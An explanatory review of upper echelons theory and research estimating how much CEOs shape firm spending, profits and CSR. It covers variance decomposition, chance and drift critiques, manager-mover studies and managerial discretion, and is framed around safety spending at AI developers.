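# Do executives' beliefs shape what firms spend? Management research and its bearing on safety at AI developers

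## The theory that firms reflect their top executives

Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in 1984, is the claim that a firm's choices partly reflect the experiences, values and personalities of its top executives. It has become the usual starting point for research on whether chief executives (CEOs) affect how much their firms invest, borrow, innovate or spend on people other than shareholders. *The impact of CEO attributes on corporate decision-making and outcomes* (Osei Bonsu, Liu and Yawson, 2023) reviews 232 articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 29 accounting, finance and management journals. About 77% of the studies dealt with firms in the United States.

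The same question arises about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders' beliefs might help predict what share of staff, computing power or money they will devote to preventing harm. Nobody has decades of data on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from older industries. Most of the researchers who gathered it started from Hambrick and Mason's argument.

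### From the situation to the choice

Hambrick and Mason's *Upper Echelons* (1984) made the fairly modest claim that managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a firm's strategic choices and performance. It started from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is that people have too little knowledge and too little capacity for calculation to find the best option in a complicated situation. An executive who faces a new competitor or an accident at a plant has more information than anyone could take in, and much of it is ambiguous. The situation doesn't dictate the answer, so competent executives can reach different ones, which is a reason to study them.

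The review *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) describes a three-stage filter between a situation and an executive's picture of it. For example, a chemical company's plants may have had several small leaks.

1. **Limited field of vision.** Executives direct their attention to some parts of the firm and its surroundings and away from others. A CEO who came up through sales watches customers and rivals, and the maintenance logs never reach her desk.
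2. **Selective perception.** Executives take in only some of what lies within their field of vision. A CEO who does receive the logs, along with forty other reports, may read five of the forty-one.
3. **Interpretation.** Executives make sense of what they have noticed in the light of what they already think. Of two CEOs who read the same log, one sees proof that the safety valves work, and the other sees a warning.

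The executive then chooses based on whatever picture remains. An executive may therefore fail to spend on precaution for different reasons, and the failure involves disagreement about what the facts mean only if it happens at the interpretation stage. Hambrick and Mason also used "strategic choice" broadly, to include informal choices and indecision, so on their account a CEO who never gets round to the question of valves has still made a choice about them.

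### Beliefs, values, traits and experiences

Bekos and Chari divide what the executive brings to the filter into two parts. The "cognitive base" is the executive's knowledge and assumptions about future events and their consequences, and values are principles for ranking those consequences. In other words, a belief is what an executive takes to be true, and a value is what the executive wants or thinks worth paying for. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to the same kind of decision.

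Executives who hold the same belief can spend differently because their values differ. Suppose two executives run similar chemical plants and agree that there is a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year. A leak would do $50 million of damage, $10 million to the firm and $40 million to neighbours who cannot recover their losses. Better valves would remove the risk at a cost of $500,000 a year. One executive counts the harm to everybody, so her expected loss is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year, and she buys the valves. The other counts only the harm to the firm, so his expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year, and he does not buy them.

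A third executive cares about the neighbours as much as the first but puts the chance of a leak at 0.5%. Her expected loss is $250,000 a year, so she doesn't buy the valves either. The accounts would look the same under her as under the executive who ignores the neighbours, but different things would change their minds. An engineering study that proved the risk to be 2% would change her decision but not his, while a law that made firms pay for their neighbours' losses would change his but not hers. All three follow the same rule, buying the valves when $p \times L > C$, where $p$ is the chance of a leak, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost of preventing it. The value of $p$ depends on an executive's beliefs, and whose losses count towards $L$ depends on the executive's values.

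A trait is a disposition that stays fairly stable across situations, such as a dislike of risk. An executive who strongly dislikes risk might pay $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200,000, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. An experience is something that happened to the executive, such as working at a plant that leaked. It affects spending only through the other three. It may raise the executive's estimate of the danger, make the neighbours matter more to her, or make her more cautious in general. A researcher who finds that executives with this experience spend more on safety still does not know which of these happened.

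Researchers have not studied the four equally. In *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*, Bromiley and Rau (2016) reviewed 149 articles from roughly ten years. They found an "explosion" of research on CEOs' personalities and on how top teams interact, but much still to do on cognition, meaning how executives process information and frame problems. Osei Bonsu and colleagues sort their much larger collection under demographic attributes and experience, social and political networks, and underlying attributes such as personality, values and ideology. Neither review has a heading for executives' beliefs about a particular hazard, and the closest topic is overconfidence, which both treat as part of personality.

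### Proxies and the black box

The heads of large companies seldom take psychological tests for researchers, and a researcher studying decisions from twenty years ago can't go back and administer one. Hambrick and Mason therefore proposed using facts that anyone can look up, such as an executive's age, schooling and career, as proxies for the executive's psychology.

Bekos and Chari count seven observable characteristics that researchers use as proxies for how executives think: age, functional background (the kind of department an executive rose through), other career experience, education, socioeconomic background, financial position, and how much the members of the top team differ on all of these. Each comes with a hypothesis. Younger managers supposedly accept more risk, and later studies did find that they change strategy more and spend more on research and development. Executives from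 production or accounting attend to efficiency, while those from marketing or research favour new products. New CEOs make more changes than long-serving ones, who have grown attached to the status quo. Executives with large shareholdings lean towards investments that take longer to pay off. These proxies are convenient, and they also let other researchers check a result by looking up the same data, such as birth dates.

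*How influential is experience*, a study of demography and cognition in large diversified firms, quotes Hambrick and Mason's early concession that their approach, which relies on proxies such as age, bypasses "important but complex psychological issues" in favour of "broad tendencies". They expected later researchers to study the psychology if the proxies predicted anything. Critics have since called this the black box problem, because researchers observe an executive's age and a firm's spending but nothing in between.

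For example, according to Osei Bonsu and colleagues, researchers commonly explain the effects of an executive's age by risk aversion, career concerns, or agency theory, which deals with conflicts of interest between managers and owners. A young CEO who raises the research budget may enjoy risk, want to build a reputation, or expect to still be in the job when the research produces results. Age alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and none of them is a belief about whether the research will succeed. Proxies are also noisy, since people of the same age and professional background can differ widely in how much risk they take. Bekos and Chari think this noise may explain some of the field's inconsistent findings, and Osei Bonsu and colleagues found that the choice of measure does affect the result.

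Some researchers have studied how executives' characteristics come to affect their firms. Bekos and Chari describe work by Cho and Hambrick (2006) on airlines after deregulation, which found that managers' attention explained part of the link between the make-up of top teams and changes in strategy. Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that CEOs' personality was related to performance entirely through how their teams made decisions. Others have looked for more direct proxies for executives' thinking, such as political donations as a proxy for ideology. Donations are better evidence than age of what an executive wants, but they reveal little about what the executive expects to happen.

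### What Hambrick added in 2007

*Upper Echelons Theory* (Hambrick, 2007), written at the invitation of the editor of the *Academy of Management Review*, which had published the original article, restated the premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities "greatly influence" how they interpret their situations and, in turn, affect their choices. The strong wording applies to interpretation, and much can intervene between how executives interpret a situation and what their firm spends. Most of the refinements Hambrick discussed concern these intervening factors.

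The best known is managerial discretion, the range of options open to an executive. The theory predicts that an executive's characteristics will show in what the firm does when discretion is wide, but not when it is absent. Discretion varies with the country, the industry, the firm and the person. The theory's claim about firms is therefore conditional, and a study may find no effect only because the executives in it had no choice.

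The influence of executives' personalities may also depend on how demanding their jobs are. Hambrick, Finkelstein and Mooney (2005), in *Executive job demands*, observed that executive jobs differ greatly in difficulty and that research on strategic decisions had largely ignored this. They argue that executives who lack the time to analyse a situation tend to take mental shortcuts and rely on past experience and their own dispositions. Their choices then reflect objective conditions less closely. If that is right, leaders' personalities should show most in firms under the greatest strain. The evidence is thin, however, and Bromiley and Rau found only a couple of studies of the job itself among their 149 articles. Zhu, Jia and Li (2022), in *Executive Job Demands and Firm Innovation*, remark that Hambrick had called job demands one of the theory's most important constructs, yet nobody had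 examined how they affect innovation.

Hambrick also reconsidered which executives to study. The 1984 article recommended the whole top management team, meaning the CEO and the executives who report to the CEO, because CEOs share power. Some evidence supports this. Papadakis and Barwise (2002) found that the team's characteristics mattered more in decisions than the CEO's alone. But by 2007 Hambrick accepted that many top teams hardly work as teams, since their members deal with the CEO one at a time and seldom with each other. In such a firm it makes more sense to study the few people in charge of a particular decision. For a research budget, they might be the CEO, the finance chief and the head of research. Bekos and Chari add that CEOs are the most powerful people in their firms and that CEOs' characteristics predict strategy by themselves. Most of the studies that bear on spending look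 at the CEO, partly for this reason and probably partly because data on one person are easier to get.

### The view that leaders matter little

Hambrick and Mason argued against a well-established position, which Bekos and Chari trace to two schools of thought from the years just before 1984. Both schools treat firms as slow to change and constrained by their surroundings.

Population ecology, which Hannan and Freeman proposed in 1977, studies firms roughly as a biologist studies a species. It holds that most firms cannot adapt when conditions change, because they have sunk money into buildings and equipment and trained people to use them, their departments defend their budgets, and their contracts bind them for years. Firms badly suited to the new conditions fail and better suited ones replace them, so an industry may be transformed even if no leader has changed a firm much.

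Institutional theory, in DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 version, addresses a different question, why firms in the same industry become so alike. Laws and powerful customers impose the same requirements on all of them. Firms that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful, and managers who trained at the same schools bring the same practices with them. In the example of the chemical plants, a regulator, an insurer and an industry standard might together fix the valve budget almost exactly. Replacing the executive who cares about the neighbours with the one who doesn't would then hardly change it. Many strategy theorists reached a similar conclusion by considering competition, since a firm that spends far more than its rivals on something customers do not pay for may not survive.

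Both sides can be right, depending on how much discretion executives have. Hambrick and Finkelstein introduced the idea of discretion in 1987 as "a bridge between polar views of organizations". The ecologists should be right where discretion is narrow, and Hambrick and Mason should be right where it is wide. Abatecola and Cristofaro (2020), in *Hambrick and Mason's "Upper Echelons Theory"*, find that research since 1984 has gradually weakened the theory's original assumption that leaders choose freely. Researchers still need quantitative evidence to settle how much leaders matter and under what conditions.

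### How to read the numbers

**Share of variation explained.** Suppose a firm spends 2% and then 4% of its revenue on safety in two years under one CEO, and 6% and then 8% in two years under the next. The average over the four years is 5%. A statistician measures the variation by squaring each year's distance from that average and adding up the results, which gives 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The average is 3% under the first CEO and 7% under the second. If every year had matched the average of the CEO in charge, the same sum would be 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. So the identity of the CEO "explains" 16 of the 20, or 80% of the variation.

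Researchers use more elaborate versions of this calculation to estimate the CEO effect, the share of variation across firms and years that they attribute to who is chief executive, and their estimates differ widely. The 80% figure refers to differences in spending, not to how much of the safety budget the CEO decides. If all CEOs thought alike, the share would be close to zero even if each had complete control. Chance also contributes to the share. The four yearly figures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and on average a split explains a third of the variation. That average follows from arithmetic alone, whether or not CEOs have any influence.

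**Fixed effects.** Chemical firms spend more on safety than software firms do, whoever runs them. To keep such differences from passing for the influence of executives, researchers give each firm its own constant, a fixed effect, which absorbs everything about the firm that stays the same over the period. They usually do the same for each year, which takes care of events that hit all firms at once, such as a new law. In symbols,

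$$y_{it} = a_i + d_t + m_j + e_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the spending of firm $i$ in year $t$, $a_i$ the constant for the firm, $d_t$ the constant for the year, $m_j$ the constant for the executive $j$ then in charge, and $e_{it}$ whatever is left over. The comparison is now between a firm and itself under different leadership. The method has a blind spot. If one person runs a firm for the whole period and never runs another, no calculation can separate $m_j$ from $a_i$, and founders who stay on are often in that position. Nor do fixed effects deal with things that change inside a firm at about the same time as its CEO.

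Boards often choose a CEO who suits what they already intend to do. Bekos and Chari give the example of firms that appoint an outsider in order to break with the past. The strategy changes after the appointment, but the new CEO is carrying out a mandate. Similarly, after an accident, a board may decide to double the safety budget and then look for a CEO with a reputation for caution. Spending rises when she arrives, and even with firm fixed effects, the data look the same as they would if she had caused the rise. Hambrick wrote in *Upper Echelons Theory* (2016), his entry for The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, that dozens of studies had confirmed the theory's basic logic. An association between executives and strategies confirms that logic only to the extent that selection can't explain it.

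One partial remedy is to look at exogenous turnover, where the CEO changes because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, since these changes are not timed to suit a new strategy. The board still picks the successor, however, so some selection remains. Selection does little harm to a forecast of what a firm will spend, because a cautious CEO is a sign of a cautious firm whichever came first. But it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to alter the spending by replacing the CEO or changing the CEO's mind.

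## How much of a firm's conduct is due to its chief executive

Researchers have been estimating the CEO effect since Lieberson and O'Connor studied large corporations in 1972. They usually study profit, most often measured as return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of everything the firm owns. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, put the most common estimate at about 15%. But profit depends on customers, rivals and luck as well as the firm's decisions, so that estimate is a poor guide to how much CEOs shape those decisions. Researchers have made fewer estimates of the CEO's effect on decisions such as research spending, and some doubt that the usual methods can detect an executive's influence at all.

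### Adding the factors one at a time

The traditional method is to add possible explanations in a fixed order and measure how much each one improves the fit. Using yearly data on many firms, a researcher first gives each calendar year its own constant and calculates the share of the variation that the years explain. She then adds constants for each industry, each firm and finally each CEO, recording how much the explained share rises at each step. The last rise is the CEO effect. In a study that Quigley and Graffin consider typical, Crossland and Hambrick (2007) attributed 3.6% of the variation in US firms' return on assets to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the firm and 13.4% to the CEO, leaving about 52% unexplained.

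The order in which a researcher enters the explanations matters because they overlap. If a firm has had two cautious CEOs in a row, its low spending might be due to the firm or to the CEOs, and the researcher credits whichever she entered first. Quigley and Graffin found a CEO effect on profits of 18.0% when they entered firms first, as is usual, and 52.8% when they entered CEOs first. The larger number is hardly evidence that CEOs are powerful, because each CEO is identified with a particular firm, so the CEO effect also picks up differences between firms. But the smaller number also depends on a convention, since entering firms first credits them with everything that might be due to either.

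Many researchers now prefer multilevel modelling, which estimates all the layers at once and accounts for CEOs being grouped within firms and firms within industries. They assume that CEOs' contributions follow a bell curve and estimate its width, rather than estimating a separate constant for each CEO.

### Choosing a baseline

Both methods compare a CEO's record with the firm's average over the whole period, often 15 to 20 years. Hambrick and Quigley objected in 2014 that this average includes the CEO's own record and her successors', and that it ignores the state of the firm when she took over. They proposed comparing each CEO's record with what she inherited.

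Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary firm that has three successive CEOs, here called Adams, Baker and Cole, who serve equally long and achieve scores of 5, 10 and 12. The traditional method compares each CEO with the firm's average, which is 9, so Baker's contribution is 10 − 9 = 1. If each CEO is compared with their predecessor instead, Baker's contribution is 10 − 5 = 5, while Cole's falls from 3 to 2. Baker therefore goes from being the least distinctive of the three to being the one who made the largest change, even though the scores are the same.

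The predecessor's score is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a leader made a difference. It also tends to overstate a CEO's effect, because it credits Baker with whatever changed at the firm after she arrived, including changes that a large customer or a local campaign would have forced on anyone in the job.

Wernicke and colleagues applied this method to corporate social responsibility (CSR), voluntary action for people other than shareholders. Their main measure came from the investment firm KLD, which rates US companies annually by recording "strengths" and "concerns" in areas such as community, environment, employees and product. A firm's score is its number of strengths minus its number of concerns. They entered the year into their model first, then the average score of the firm's industry that year (leaving out the firm itself), and then the firm's CSR score,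 profitability and ability to cover its short-term debts in the two years before the CEO took over. Last, they added a constant for each CEO. The year explained 3.9% of the variation in scores, the industry 4.1%, the firm's condition before the CEO took over 33.8% and the CEO 29.8%.

A repeat of the analysis with Asset4, a rival set of ratings, on a smaller sample of 380 CEOs gave a CEO effect of 30.3%. The effect was also fairly even across types of conduct. It was lowest, at 21.2%, for KLD's concerns taken by themselves, where industry and year mattered more than they did for strengths. The lower figure matters for safety because a concern is a potential problem at the firm, while a strength is often a good programme.

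To their credit, Wernicke and colleagues also ran the older methods on the KLD ratings and published all the answers.

| Method | What counts as the CEO's contribution | Sample | CEO effect on CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor baseline | Any departure from what the CEO inherited | 1,199 CEOs, 819 firms | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | The estimated spread among CEOs within firms | 1,935 CEOs, 793 firms | 22.3% |
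| Movers and their colleagues | Differences among all CEOs of firms that a mover once ran | 159 CEOs, 92 firms | 15.3% |
| Adding factors in order | Whatever remains after year, industry and firm | 1,935 CEOs, 793 firms | 12.7% |
| Movers only | What a CEO takes from one firm to another | 48 CEOs, 92 firms | 6.8% |

The samples differ, so the methods don't account for all of the spread in the estimates. Only the 22.3% and the 12.7% come from the same CEOs and firms, and there the choice of method alone nearly doubles the estimated effect. The 6.8% comes from 48 people who each ran at least two firms. It is low partly because the researchers kept the years in which other people ran those firms but didn't give those people their own constants, so any differences among them counted as firm effects or as unexplained. Wernicke and colleagues add that CEOs who change firms may not be typical.

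They favour the 29.8%, but their main sample averages fewer than one and a half CEOs per firm, so many firms contribute only one. For such a firm, the CEO's constant is the part of its later scores that the year, the industry and the three inherited facts did not predict. Some of that is surely the CEO's doing, but the calculation can't show how much. All five figures also describe ratings, which a firm can improve by publishing a policy that costs almost nothing, so none of them estimates the CEO's influence over spending.

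### How much of it is chance

Markus Fitza argued that much of the measured CEO effect comes from random variation. Carrier Management (2015) reported that he used data on the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012. In Fitza (2014), *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, he first estimated the CEO effect on return on assets in the traditional way and got 17.7%. He then replaced every firm's profits with random numbers, kept the firm and CEO names, and ran the same calculation 100 times. It still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%, even though the random numbers contained no real one. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in performance was clearly distinguishable from luck.

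The 13.3% follows from arithmetic. Fitting $k$ extra constants to $N$ rows of pure noise explains, on average, $k/(N-1)$ of the variance. In the earlier example of four yearly figures split between two CEOs, distinguishing the CEOs takes one extra constant, so the expected share is 1/(4 − 1), or a third. Quigley and Graffin rebuilt Fitza's sample, leaving out CEOs who served only one year, and had 20,348 rows, 1,399 firms and 3,627 CEOs. Once each firm has a constant, distinguishing its CEOs takes one fewer constant than it has CEOs, or about 2,228 across all firms. Dividing that by 20,347 gives 11%, which matches the 11.0% CEO effect they found with random profits.

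Quigley and Graffin's answer was that Fitza had left out a standard correction. Adjusted R-squared is the explained share with a deduction for the number of constants used:

$$R^2_{adj} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\frac{N-1}{N-k-1}$$

where $R^2$ is the unadjusted share. With this correction, the CEO effect was 13.0% in the real data and 0.0% in the random data. With a multilevel model, it was about 22% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

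The criticism of Fitza's deduction for chance seems to be right. He subtracted the whole CEO effect he found in random profits from the effect in real profits. But the random profits were all noise, while year, industry, firm and CEO together explained more than half of the variation in the real ones. Chance could therefore account for less of the variation in the real data, so he should have subtracted less.

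Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017) that more advanced methods do not remove the problem under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects performance. This objection is worth taking seriously because the correction works when each year's luck is independent of the last, as it was in the random data, but real firms have runs of good and bad years.

Suppose a firm's CSR score rises by one point a year for twelve years, from 1 to 12, for reasons that have nothing to do with its leaders. Three CEOs serve four years each, and their average scores are 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. Adding up the squared distances from the overall average of 6.5, as in the safety-budget example, gives a total variation of 143, of which 128 lies between the CEOs. So the identity of the CEO "explains" 90% of the variation, and the adjusted figure is still 87%. Including a constant for each calendar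 year would remove the trend if every firm shared it, but not if it were peculiar to one firm. Wernicke and colleagues used adjusted figures for their predecessor baseline, which corrects for chance variation from year to year but not for this kind of drift.

Similar doubts apply to the finding that CEOs have become more important. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO effect” increased in recent decades?*, examined 1,015 US firms over 60 years. Adding the factors in order, they estimated the CEO effect on return on sales (profit divided by revenue) at 4.1% for 1950–1969, 10.9% for 1970–1989 and 16.2% for 1990–2009. The share due to the industry fell from 38.7% in the earliest period to 3.7% in the latest. They suggest that Americans came to regard CEOs as more significant partly because they were. But the unexplained share also rose, from 12.3% to 44.7%, as profits became much more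 erratic, and erratic profits inflate the CEO effect when researchers add factors in order without a correction. The effect also tripled in their multilevel models, from 8.6% to 26.4%, so some of the growth is probably real. Quigley et al. (2021), who compare private with public firms, note that the effect also depends on the country.

### When the CEO leaves for reasons of health or age

Drift and selection are rival explanations for a CEO effect. Researchers can partly test for selection by looking at exogenous turnover, meaning departures through death, illness or ordinary retirement.

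Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, used exogenous CEO departures to test whether CEOs bring personal styles to their firms' policies. If they do, policies should shift in one direction or another when a new CEO arrives, even if nobody wanted a shift. Fee and colleagues found that policies varied no more than normal after exogenous departures, but changed abnormally after other departures, when the board may have wanted a change.

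CEOs may still matter. The changes after those other departures were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues read this as a sign that CEOs do cause changes, but ones that the board anticipated when it chose them. If so, a new CEO may be necessary for a change of policy, but someone trying to predict the change would do better to study what the board was looking for.

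Wernicke and colleagues reached a different result using some of the same departures, which came from data Fee and colleagues had given them on turnovers up to 2006. For later years, they counted a departure as a natural retirement if the CEO was aged 63 to 71 and the firm had above-median profitability. Among the combined 359 exogenous turnovers, the CEO effect on CSR was 26.9%, only slightly below the 29.8% in the full sample. They took the similarity as evidence that boards' plans do not explain the effect.

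CEOs may have more freedom over CSR than over the policies that Fee and colleagues studied, as Wernicke and colleagues suggest is plausible. But the two studies also tested different things. Fee and colleagues looked for changes larger than normal, while Wernicke and colleagues measured how much of the variation the CEO constants absorbed, without a comparison with firms that kept their CEO. If a firm's CSR score drifts for reasons unrelated to its CEO, this method will still show a CEO effect, whether the last CEO retired at 65 or was forced out by the board. The 26.9% is therefore decent evidence against the explanation that boards plan changes of CEO and CSR together, but weak evidence against drift.

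### Following executives from firm to firm

If an executive has a personal way of running things, it should go with her when she changes jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, used this idea to separate the effects of executives from those of firms. They followed just over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large US firms, about 600 firms in all. They estimated each firm's expected conduct from the firm's own constant, the year and changing facts such as its size and cash flow, and then added a constant for each manager.

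The adjusted explained share rose by 5 percentage points for spending on research and development, by the same amount for advertising, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. For capital spending, meaning plant and equipment, the model already explained 91% of the variation without the managers. CEOs added 3 points, and all managers together added more than 5. Only 117 people in the sample, a minority, moved from one CEO post to another. The rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions.

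These percentages are small because firms differ so much from each other to begin with, but the differences between managers were still large. Bertrand and Schoar ranked managers by their estimated effect on a firm's rate of capital spending. The gap between a manager a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up was 0.20, compared with an average rate of about 0.30. Some of that gap must be estimation error, although Bertrand and Schoar gave less weight to imprecise estimates to allow for this.

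Bertrand and Schoar also found that when a manager's first firm departed from expectations, the second tended to depart in the same direction. For instance, a manager associated with 1% of extra debt at the first firm was associated with about half a percent at the second. They then repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier. The relationship almost disappeared, so the changes had come after the manager's arrival. This counts against the idea that boards had already begun the changes and merely picked a suitable person to continue them, though a board could have decided on a change and waited for the new manager before starting.

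Bertrand and Schoar asked only whether policies change systematically with the people in charge. They did not claim to have measured cause and effect, noting that there is "no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms". In a laboratory experiment reported in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned managers to several teams each. After controlling for the skills of the individual members, they found that managers mattered greatly for how well the teams did. People who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers picked at random. The experiment shows that a manager can affect a small team's performance, but it does not show that a CEO decides the research budget of a large company.

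### Careers reassigned at random

Later studies found the evidence on managers' styles much less reliable than it had seemed. Fee and colleagues found no sign that managers take their styles from one employer to another. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. They then repeated the analysis with managers randomly assigned to firms where they had never worked. The managers could not have influenced these firms, yet the estimated effects were "generally as strong" as those in the real data. Jarosiewicz and Ross concluded that the apparent influence of managers may be largely a statistical artefact.

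Drift would help explain this. If a firm's research spending rises slowly over twenty years, a constant for any block of consecutive years will pick up some of the rise, whichever manager is assigned to those years. According to Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, Fee and colleagues tested this possibility by inventing outcomes in which each year's value depended partly on the year before. The manager effects were still statistically significant, even though no manager had influenced these outcomes.

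The scrambling test also has faults. An econometrician's blog post, *Faulty Logic?* (2023), criticizes the version that Fee and colleagues used ten years before Jarosiewicz and Ross. Fee and colleagues randomly reassigned CEOs who changed firms to new employers, repeated this 1,000 times and found that the CEO effects usually remained highly significant. The blogger simulated 100 firms over ten years under 100 CEOs who, by design, had a large influence on results. The CEO effects were still overwhelmingly significant after scrambling, because a scrambled CEO's constant still describes a real firm's years under a real leader and so picks up that leader's influence under the wrong name.

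So a significant result after scrambling doesn't prove that the original result was spurious. But in the blogger's simulation, using the wrong names reduced the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the data favour the existence of CEO effects, from 162 to about 50. Fee and colleagues reported that the F-statistic was in some cases larger after scrambling, and Jarosiewicz and Ross found little overall weakening. The blog post explains why effects can remain significant after scrambling, but not why they would be as strong as the real ones.

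Carow simulated 10,000 datasets in which individual people affected their firms, then scrambled each one. People's effects remained statistically significant after scrambling in 8,774 of them, which supports the blogger's complaint. However, the share of variation that people explained fell after scrambling in 9,064. A real influence therefore usually produces a drop, and the absence of one counts against it. The main exception is data in which few people change firms, because moving someone who has only worked in one place alters little. Carow advises against rejecting the whole approach, and recommends that researchers scramble both their own data and simulated data with the same pattern of careers and a known influence, then compare the two drops.

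Carow also generated 10,000 datasets in which firms differed but individuals had no influence. The standard significance test still found an influence in 2,489 of them, mostly where few people moved. Fee and colleagues had also judged the test inappropriate for identifying styles. Bertrand and Schoar's estimate of 5 points for research spending may be about right, but these results mean it needs to be confirmed with a better test.

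### What a CEO effect leaves open

Even an estimate free of these problems would not show the direction of a CEO's influence. The calculation squares each departure from the average, so a CEO who cuts a budget can contribute as much as one who raises it. In the safety-budget example, spending rose under the second CEO, and the CEO's identity explained 80% of the variation. The share would still be 80% if the two had served in the opposite order and spending had fallen.

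The CEO's constant covers everything distinctive about the years in which that person was in charge, including the work of other executives. In *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019) separated the effects of 2,687 CEOs from those of 11,501 other top managers. The other managers' effects on performance were important but smaller than the CEOs'. Managers the CEO had appointed had a large effect, so part of what researchers attribute to CEOs may come from the people they hire.

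Most importantly, a CEO effect doesn't show which of the CEO's qualities is responsible, as Quigley and Hambrick acknowledge of their own method. A CEO effect of 30% on CSR could arise because CEOs differ in how much they care about outsiders, in what they believe CSR does for profits, in their appetite for risk or in their competence. Wernicke and colleagues point out that an individual attribute can't matter more than CEOs do altogether, which makes the CEO effect a rough upper limit on the influence of any one belief. But if a board always appoints people who worry about accidents, that worry doesn't vary within the firm, and a researcher who gives each firm a constant will attribute its influence to the firm rather than to its CEOs. A forecast that uses these percentages could therefore understate how much such a belief matters.

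Some researchers have tried to link the estimated effects to facts about the managers. Bertrand and Schoar found that CEOs from older generations made more conservative decisions and that managers with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies on average. In the experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, skill at economic decisions strongly predicted who managed well, but demographic characteristics did not. However, none of these facts is a belief about a danger.

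## When executives are free to act on what they believe

The CEO effects in the previous section are averages over firms whose executives had very different amounts of freedom. Hambrick and Finkelstein proposed their theory of managerial discretion to explain where that freedom comes from. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the studies that followed.

### Three sources of discretion

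According to Hambrick and Finkelstein, executives' discretion depends on the industry, the organisation and the person. Executives have more discretion in industries where products differ a lot from firm to firm, the market is growing and demand is volatile. They have less when a few firms dominate the market, when regulation is heavy, or when suppliers and customers are powerful. The head of a firm that makes unusual machines can try several designs and prices, while the head of a water company has to supply a standard product through existing pipes at a price the regulator approves.

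An organisation's size, age and settled culture reduce its executives' discretion because routines and formal roles are hard to change. Employees whose standing depends on the present way of working also reduce it, as does money already invested in plant. Spare resources increase discretion, especially cash, unused borrowing capacity and talented staff who could move to other work. A firm can have both kinds of factor at once. Wangrow and colleagues mention Google, Microsoft and Intel, whose executives had enough resources to explore many options but probably also faced bureaucracies that held them back.

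The personal factors include an executive's power base, attachment to the status quo, tolerance for ambiguity and locus of control, which is whether people think events depend mainly on their own actions or on outside forces such as luck. A 1982 study by Miller, Kets de Vries and Toulouse found that CEOs who believed in their own influence innovated more, took greater risks and more often chose strategies that differed from their competitors'. Two executives in the same position can have different amounts of discretion because one sees an option that the other misses.

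Beliefs can affect spending in two ways. A CEO's belief about a danger affects which option she prefers, and her belief about what she can change affects which options she considers. If she expects a leak at her plant but is convinced that competition leaves no money for valves, she will spend the same as a CEO who thinks the plant is safe.

Much of the theory remains untested. Wangrow and colleagues' search found more than 500 articles, but many mentioned discretion only in passing, to justify studying executives. Few researchers had tried to test Hambrick and Finkelstein's claims directly. Those who measured discretion mostly looked at the industry, so there is less evidence about the organisation and the executive.

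### Discretion does not guarantee change

Hambrick and Finkelstein also warned that "discretion allows change and variations but does not ensure it", since an executive with many options may still prefer to leave things as they are. They concluded that when discretion is low, we can predict that a firm will keep its present strategy, because its executive has no alternatives, but when discretion is high, we can't predict that the strategy will change.

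Suppose regulation and competition force firms in one industry to spend between 3% and 4% of revenue on safety, while firms in another can spend anything from 1% to 10%. One CEO wants to spend 2% and another wants to spend 8%. In the first industry they will spend 3% and 4%, and in the second 2% and 8%, so the same disagreement produces a gap six times as wide in the second. But if both want to spend 4%, they will spend the same amount in either industry, and a researcher will find no CEO effect even in the second, where they were free to differ.

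When the CEO effect is larger in one group of firms than in another, the CEOs in that group may have had more freedom, or they may have differed more from one another.

### Comparing industries, firms and countries

To test whether CEOs matter more where they have more discretion, researchers first need to know which industries allow it. Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995), in *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, asked a panel of academics to rate industries. The academics' ratings were very consistent, agreed strongly with those of a panel of securities analysts, and were closely related to measurable industry features of the kind Hambrick and Finkelstein had proposed. The academics rated only 17 industries. Hambrick and Abrahamson used the measurable features to estimate ratings for another 53, as Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) explain in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on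 Corporate Performance*.

Wernicke and colleagues used these ratings to compare the CEO effect on corporate social responsibility (CSR) scores in the 40% of industries with the most discretion and the 40% with the least, leaving out the middle fifth because it was hard to classify. The effect was 32.7% in the high-discretion industries and 27.0% in the low-discretion ones. They also split the CEOs by how much slack, or spare resources, they had inherited, measured as the ratio of a firm's short-term assets to its short-term debts. The effect was 32.9% among CEOs who had inherited a lot of slack and 27.0% among those who had inherited little.

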